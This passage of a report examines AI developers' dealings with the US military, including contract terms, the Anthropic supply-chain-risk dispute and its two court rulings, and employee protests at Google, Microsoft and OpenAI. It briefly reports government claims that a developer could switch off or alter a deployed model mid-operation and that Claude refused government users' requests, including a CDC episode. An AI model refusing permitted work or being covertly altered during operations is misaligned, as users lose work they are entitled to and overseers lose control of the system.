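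Open topics attracted younger firms, but that does not seem to explain the difference, because the benefit was similar for firms that had applied to Conventional topics before. Even among Conventional topics, the vaguer ones led to more patents. One of the four authors worked for the Air Force and another was an unpaid government adviser, which calls for some caution, although the scoring and the cutoff left little room to choose favourable comparisons. The awards were small and went to small firms, but the result suggests that a military can get more from companies with their own products and customers by asking what they have than by telling them what to build.

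Howell and colleagues use Anduril as an example. The company makes drones, sensors and the software that runs them. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, founded it in 2017 with several partners and venture capital backing, and it won an Open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build a new type of drone aircraft.

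Palantir, a data-analysis company founded in 2003, won Army business through a lawsuit. In 2016 it sued the Army for planning to pay contractors to develop a new intelligence system without considering products already on sale, citing a 1994 law that tells agencies to prefer commercial products where they can. Palantir won, an appeals court agreed in 2018, and the Army later bought its software. Palantir also later took on much of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing drone footage with AI.

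Palantir and Anduril both develop products with their own or their investors' money and then sell them, so they carry the risk that the Pentagon will not want them, and they keep the intellectual property. In this respect they resemble AI developers more than Lockheed Martin does. Anduril does not build to the military's requirements, but it still depends on military buyers because its customers are mostly armed forces. Palantir also sells to hospitals, banks and manufacturers.

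### Who answers for a dangerous design

Companies that build to government specifications also get a legal protection that sellers of finished products generally lack. In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, arguing that water pressure would hold the outward-opening escape hatch shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

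The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a five-to-four decision, set out when state law cannot hold a contractor liable for the design of military equipment. There are three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

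Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that officials should make the trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness in military design. Federal law already stops people from suing the government over such judgments. If they could sue the contractor instead, it would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway.

The third condition exists to give companies a strong reason to report dangers they know of. Without it, a company could stay silent, keep the contract and owe nothing.

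However, the rule covers only dangers the supplier already knows about, so it does not reward looking for more. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that it protects a contractor however blatant the defect, as long as the contractor missed it, and that the government's approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp". Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule, under which a contractor that helped with the design would have had to tell the government about safer alternatives as well as the risk. The majority rejected this because it did not want to discourage contractors from helping with design. A company that has warned officials can therefore build the dangerous version if they accept it. It may still fix the problem to protect its reputation or because its engineers insist, but liability law no longer gives it much reason to.

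The warning also goes only to the government. The crew who fly the helicopter may never hear of it.

A general-purpose AI model that the Pentagon buys unmodified would probably fall outside this protection. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders standard helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer stays liable. A developer that retrained its model to the Pentagon's order, so that it refused fewer requests, would have a better claim. But it is hard to say what a "reasonably precise" specification would be for a system whose outputs nobody can list in advance. A developer that cannot monitor its model on a classified network will also learn of few of its failures there, so it will have less to warn the government about.

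A second ruling made the buyer's instructions matter even more. Under a military program that required local hiring, the contractor Fluor had hired Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, to work at a US base in Afghanistan, where he killed 5 people and wounded 17 in a suicide bombing. Winston Hencely, one of the wounded soldiers, sued Fluor for supervising Nayeb negligently, and in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) explains that *Boyle* covers what the government told a contractor to do, and Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. The dissenters feared that such suits would bring combat decisions and sensitive documents into court. Congress could still pass a law giving contractors wider protection.

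A contractor worried about lawsuits is therefore safest when it delivers exactly what the government ordered and reports the dangers it knows of. An AI company that quietly kept a safeguard the Pentagon had asked it to remove could lose its protection from lawsuits, because its product would no longer match the specification. It would do better to object openly before signing the contract.

### How dependent each side is

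Whether a company can afford to object depends partly on how much of its revenue it would lose. Carril and Duggan report that the US government accounts for about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. Palantir's annual report for 2024 put the share from all its government customers, American and foreign, at 55%.

If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million ceiling of a July 2025 agreement with an AI developer in one year, which is a generous assumption, the agreement would make up about 40% of sales at a company with just over $500 million in revenue. California's law classes frontier developers above that threshold as "large". Anthropic said in August 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, which makes the share at most 4%. At $50 billion it would be 0.4%. The government's true share is somewhat higher, because these figures leave out sales to intelligence agencies,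 to civilian departments and through other contractors.

To get 70% of its revenue from the government, as Lockheed Martin does, a developer with $4.8 billion in other sales would need $11.2 billion a year from it, or 56 times the $200 million ceiling. No frontier developer was close to that in 2025. A company that gets 4% of its revenue from the government can turn down the Pentagon and lose little, while Lockheed Martin could refuse a single program but could not give up the Pentagon as a customer.

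The buyer also depends on the seller. The Pentagon cannot easily drop Lockheed Martin, one of only three American suppliers of tactical missiles. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that a prime contractor with no competitor can dictate terms, timelines and costs to the government. Carril and Duggan's cost results suggest that this overstates the problem, at least for the 1990s. Still, neither side can easily leave, so they argue about price and schedule.

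In AI, neither side depends that heavily on the other. Anthropic could keep its usage restrictions because little of its revenue came from the military. But its refusal did not make the Pentagon accept its terms, because the Pentagon could move most of its classified work to other vendors. The firms that won better patent terms in 1940 had more bargaining power because they had few substitutes. Refusing gives one AI developer little bargaining power while three comparable companies are willing to sign.

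A government's share of a developer's sales also understates its leverage. A government that accounts for 4% of sales can threaten a much larger part of them by designating the developer a supply-chain risk. The developer can then lose business with other companies that hold defence contracts, and that business may be worth far more than the government agreement itself.

A firm can also come to depend on a defence buyer before it earns much revenue from it. Howell and colleagues think small Open awards helped firms raise venture capital because investors saw a large defence customer behind them. A company that has raised money on that expectation will find it awkward to leave. This matters less for the established AI developers, which have many other customers, than for a start-up building only military models.

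The government's dependence could grow too. Commercial products usually come without the detailed technical data that another firm would need to maintain them, and the Pentagon's report warns that a single locked component can tie a whole weapons system to its vendor. Replacing a language model is easier than replacing a jet engine, as the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic shows, but it would get harder if a developer trained a model on classified data for years and kept the rights to the result. The report advises settling such rights at the start, while several companies are still competing for the contract. A developer that wants limits on how the government uses its model would rather negotiate once the Pentagon relies on the model, but by then the developer may rely on the Pentagon as well.

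## Contracts and court rulings since 2025

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's models in 2024 under limits set by the company, and in the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove those limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer. It then sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Much of the public evidence comes from those suits and from another that forced the Pentagon to release its contracts with the four leading developers.

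### What the July 2025 agreements contain

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the four agreements of July 2025. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork about them, much of it heavily redacted. Each developer agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

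Besides model access, all four agreements include the same information-sharing term. It lets the Pentagon give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and join exercises that simulate real situations. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

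The developers therefore advise the buyer on what it should want, which in the older defence industry was mostly the Pentagon's job. They also agreed to forecast the dangers of coming models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest, and that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and emphasised risks that suit the companies. The objection holds if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone. But the people building the next model know things about it that nobody else does, so it is probably better to have independent testers check the forecasts than to stop asking for them.

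Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, sees a contradiction between the companies' public limits and the contracts they signed. The contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", yet Anthropic and OpenAI later spoke of firm limits on autonomous weapons. The wording alone doesn't prove a contradiction, because a drone that maps a building is also an autonomous system. The list of what the companies delivered would settle the question. Later versions of the contracts added items to that list, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

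### The order to accept any lawful use

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy for the department. In one section, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" and told officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract to buy AI services.

An agency might hold ten million legally collected records about Americans but have only enough analysts to read a few thousand. Existing law might not stop it from having a model read the rest, because lawmakers never expected anyone to be able to. A developer's usage policy could forbid this, while a contract clause permitting any lawful use would allow it.

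The practical argument for the order is that a military buying from many vendors, each with its own policy, would need to know which tool could do which job, and could find out in the middle of an operation that it had chosen the wrong one. Hegseth said more bluntly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The drawback is that the remaining limit depends on how government lawyers interpret the law, and few outsiders will learn their interpretation when the work is classified.

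### Anthropic's two restrictions

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California order that decided one of the two suits, is the fullest public account of the dispute. It draws on months of emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war for research and engineering.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good until the end of 2025. A Pentagon agency had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. The military mostly used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare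 and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was only a contractual promise, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted to remove all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of those that remained but kept the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. According to Biddle, the final break came over a follow-up agreement for classified networks.

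Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address", and that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could resolve the objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain unless Congress changed the law or Anthropic changed its mind. Amodei also told Michael that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave, and that Anthropic did not mean to second-guess how the Pentagon runs its operations.

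Michael set out the Pentagon's side in a four-page memo dated 2 March 2026. In his account, the risk from Anthropic rose in steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It asked for a role in approving operations.
3. It used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract allowed.

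He also made the technical argument that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits.

The record shows that Anthropic did insist on terms beyond the law, but its supposed request to approve operations was an offer. According to Michael's own later declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer would have good reason to dislike having to phone a company in the middle of an operation.

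Media reports that Anthropic gave the court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the contractor, how Claude was used in the operation. Michael wrote that this made the Pentagon doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop it.

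### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with the Pentagon, and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions.

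The two threats contradict each other, since one would keep Claude out of military systems as a danger and the other would force it into them as a necessity. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because each would hurt the company in a different way. Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, so no court has ruled on whether the act allows such an order. An order could cancel a promise in a contract fairly easily, but compelling a company's engineers to retrain a model well would be much harder.

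On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it was asking for. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

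Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March. The next day Anthropic received two letters announcing the determination, each relying on a different law, but the company did not see the determination itself until after it had sued. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was trying to show a judge how badly it had been hurt, so its estimate may be high. Even a tenth of the estimated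 2026 loss would match or exceed the $200 million ceiling on the original agreement.

The government did not act as if Claude was dangerous. Biddle cites a March Wall Street Journal report that, after Hegseth announced the ban, US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking abilities, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

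### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". In early May the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements for classified networks. The broadcaster DW counted seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also lists Oracle. A Pentagon official said in a story carried by the Miami Herald that some of the companies had active contracts, but others had only agreed to sign one later.

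OpenAI and Google appear to have accepted much the same terms on permitted uses. The Pentagon said the companies' tools would be for "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the terms OpenAI had already agreed to.

An OpenAI spokesperson also told Biddle that the company's signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper that covers both of Anthropic's restrictions and adds a third. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for demanding its restrictions, and the most likely reason it accepted OpenAI's is that the two companies wrote them differently. A clause that forbids mass surveillance only where the law already forbids it still allows any lawful use, whereas Anthropic wanted its restriction to apply even where the law did not forbid surveillance. Amodei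 took this view in a memo to his staff that leaked in March, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he wrote it hours after losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

Google has published no comparable limits. The released documents include its July 2025 agreement but not its classified contract, which the government had not handed over as of September. Google's general policy doesn't set such limits either, because the company dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

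The released contract documents also differ on oversight and staffing. OpenAI's February amendment lets the company place its engineers inside the military, including with operational commands, to help officials use the system. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the classified contracts might. OpenAI's section might give the company a check on how the military uses its model, or it might only describe the Pentagon's own procedures.

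The request for minimal refusal rates comes from two other documents. The Pentagon and OpenAI say that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such term. That is plausible, since negotiators produce many drafts, but even a draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two separate suits on 9 March because the two letters relied on different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of a 2018 law on buying information technology. Anthropic used the other suit, in a federal trial court in California, to challenge Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the exclusion under section 3252 of title 10, an older defence law.

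The early rulings differed. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her on 26 March, and within days the government's purchasing agency made Anthropic's products available again. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

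Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Congress passed section 3252 because it feared attacks on military networks. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this covers covert acts and hacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less drastic measures are not available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth stated that conclusion in his letters without discussing any alternative, although the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic, which had offered to help with the transition.

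She then turned to Michael's technical argument, which the government had largely abandoned by then. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the company cannot switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Replacing a model means training a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are hard to inspect.

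For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government would then have to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that motive in the officials' own statements. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

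The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had held the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a threat, and because talk of a designation began only after the dispute became public. These facts are strong but not conclusive evidence against the government's claim, because the order of 9 January had changed what the Pentagon demanded of every vendor. A refusal in February therefore meant something different from the same restriction a year earlier.

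She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no law allowed it.

Lin decided the case without a trial, which a judge may do when the parties don't dispute the important facts. A fact counts as undisputed if the other side chose not to contest it or had no evidence against it. The description of how Claude works inside military systems comes from Anthropic executives, and the government relied on part of it. It is probably accurate, but no independent engineer has examined the classified systems for the court. The record contains nothing about whether the military ever used Claude, or tried to use it, to surveil Americans, because neither side needed to prove it.

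### The ruling in Washington

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, used the 2018 law's broader definition of supply-chain risk. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" its function, among other effects.

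Katsas read those words in their dictionary sense, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange or control something, and to deny is to decline to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it, and does so to deny its function when the training makes Claude decline tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

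On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse instructions for making nerve agents also manipulates the product to deny a function. Applied literally, the definition covers every frontier developer that does any safety training, including OpenAI, whose spokesperson said its tools refuse uses that cross its public limits. Those companies would have to rely on the requirement that the secretary also find an exclusion necessary for national security, and the majority gave him wide latitude on that.

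The judges also described the facts differently. The majority relied on the finding that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Lin examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew, and that nothing suggested malice. Both descriptions can be true. A mistaken refusal still stops the work, which matters to a commander, but it is weak evidence that the company would commit sabotage.

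Anthropic told the court that it has no remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a better argument than Michael's, because a military that never updates its models will fall behind. The Pentagon had offered Lin's court no evidence that its tests of new versions would miss a hidden change, though no test can cover everything a language model might do. But the same worry applies to every vendor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and if that justifies excluding Anthropic, it would also justify excluding its replacements.

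Katsas addressed the speech claim briefly, agreeing that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for regulating AI. The 2018 law lets an agency act before giving notice when national security is urgent. The majority held that any mistake over notice did no harm, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

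Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only acts that are both subversive and deceptive. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also pointed out that whichever company replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

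The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier one. Under the 2018 law, a domestic company with no foreign ties can clearly be a risk. But that phrase determines who can pose a risk, and the case depended more on what conduct makes someone a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind weigh against the dictionary meaning. Henderson's reading seems better, mostly because the majority's reading leaves the words about malice and sabotage with almost no effect.

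### How both rulings can stand

The table sets the two rulings side by side.

| | Northern District of California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The broadest act covered | To "subvert" a national security system | To "manipulate" an information technology product |
| What the judges reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one exclusion | The other exclusion |
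| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Notice | Required before the government acted | Afterwards was enough |
| Less drastic measures | The Pentagon discussed none | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1 |

The two rulings do not conflict on the statutes. Conduct that falls outside a narrow definition can still fall within a broader one, and the majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The courts' jurisdictions are also separate, because Congress allowed only the Washington court to review exclusions under section 4713.

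The constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile, since the First Amendment is the same under both laws and Michael's memo was the main justification for both exclusions. One difference is that Lin also reviewed Trump's order, which covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's post, which covered business unrelated to the military. Punishment explains those actions more easily than it explains a ban limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain. The judges also considered different speech. The majority in Washington asked whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for wanting AI regulation, while Lin asked whether it was punishing the company for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's terms. Lin's question fits the events of February much better.

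In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and so may defence contractors in their other business. Government lawyers had conceded before the final rulings that the section 3252 designation did not prevent contractors from doing so, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). These restrictions are much narrower than those Hegseth threatened in February, but they go beyond the loss of a contract, because a contractor that had built Claude into a product for the Pentagon has to remove it.

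Further rulings are likely in both cases. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides then asked for a pause until the Washington case was decided. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear that case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of bad motive. Morse predicts that the full court will take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

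## Petitions, resignations and surveys of technology workers

Since 2018, employees at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed letters, staged sit-ins and sometimes resigned to press their companies to refuse military work. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026, by contrast, came from its chief executive. The employee campaigns are good evidence of what the most committed objectors want and fairly good evidence of when managers give way, but poor evidence of what other employees think.

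### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing drone footage. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the contract was worth only a few million dollars, but Greene was also pursuing a Pentagon cloud deal worth billions.

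In the spring of 2018, Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter in full. Greene had already assured employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but they replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

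About 3,000 people had signed the petition by early April. A Google spokesman said that most of the signatures came before the company could explain the project, according to an extract from the New York Times in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. About a thousand more people signed afterwards. The final total of more than 4,000 was roughly one in twenty of the 85,000 or so people then employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company. At least a dozen employees resigned.

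On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). This is unusually good evidence that a protest changed a decision, because the executive who had wanted the contract gave the reason herself, in an internal meeting. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the petition and how much from the bad press that came with it.

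Pichai published a set of AI principles a week later. Google would not develop AI for weapons but would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, so this one was narrower than they wanted, but it did affect Google's decisions for a while. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for the big cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

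The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google won a share of a new $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, and in February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by pointing to global competition over AI. The employees had won a company policy, which Google could change without asking them. The Pentagon still got its software, because Palantir took over the work.

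### Microsoft's headsets and the Nimbus sit-ins

Microsoft's management refused a similar request in February 2019. The company had won a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for American soldiers. More than 100 employees signed a letter asking it to cancel the contract and stop developing weapons. They objected that the Army wanted the headsets to "increase lethality" and wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". Within days Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion. The program later ran into trouble and Anduril took it over in 2025, more because of how the headsets performed than because of the letter.

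Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the terms forbid the companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Google had therefore agreed not to do much of what protesters later asked of it.

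In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work, and kept the contract. A month later nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military contracts. About the same share of Google's much larger workforce had signed against Maven. The DeepMind letter had no visible effect.

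### The letters of 2026

As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their companies' leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, the same two limits Anthropic was defending. The organisers verified each signer's employment but let signers stay anonymous. By 27 February, the day of the deadline, 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed, according to Lee (2026). The total reached nearly 900 within days, roughly 800 of them from Google. In a separate letter, more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on its Gemini models, The Decoder reported.

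OpenAI signed its own classified deal that same Friday, and by Monday night Altman had promised to amend it. The amended contract would explicitly bar the "intentional" surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further modification. Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

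Staff protest probably helped bring about the concession, but customers were angry too. City AM reports that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT on the Saturday was nearly 300% higher than the day before, against a typical daily change of 9%, while Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Employees and customers reacted over the same three days, so nobody can say how much each contributed. OpenAI employees who signed the letter wanted the company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it kept the deal and changed the wording. One of Anthropic's worries was that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on intentional surveillance would not cover that.

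Some of the objectors, a group of Google and OpenAI employees, then filed a brief in a personal capacity in March supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2026).

On 27 April, while Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, more than 600 of its employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject all classified work. This demand went further than the joint letter's. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the organisers said that Google had proposed contract terms against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that these were unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They argued that if Google could not check how the military used Gemini, it could prevent such uses only by staying off the networks.

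Google signed within days. The terms express a wish to avoid those uses but do not clearly forbid them. A memo told staff that the company "proudly" works with the US military. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The researcher also said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it to them.

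A few people left over the deal. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent it, then resigned because he thought it lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Kanchwala, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, used up her sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the announcement, and formally resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the larger number of AI researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

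Liguori won a concession on employees' freedom to speak, though the Pentagon contract did not change. Her employment contract barred her for life from criticising DeepMind, and she spoke out anyway. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving.

### The union vote at DeepMind

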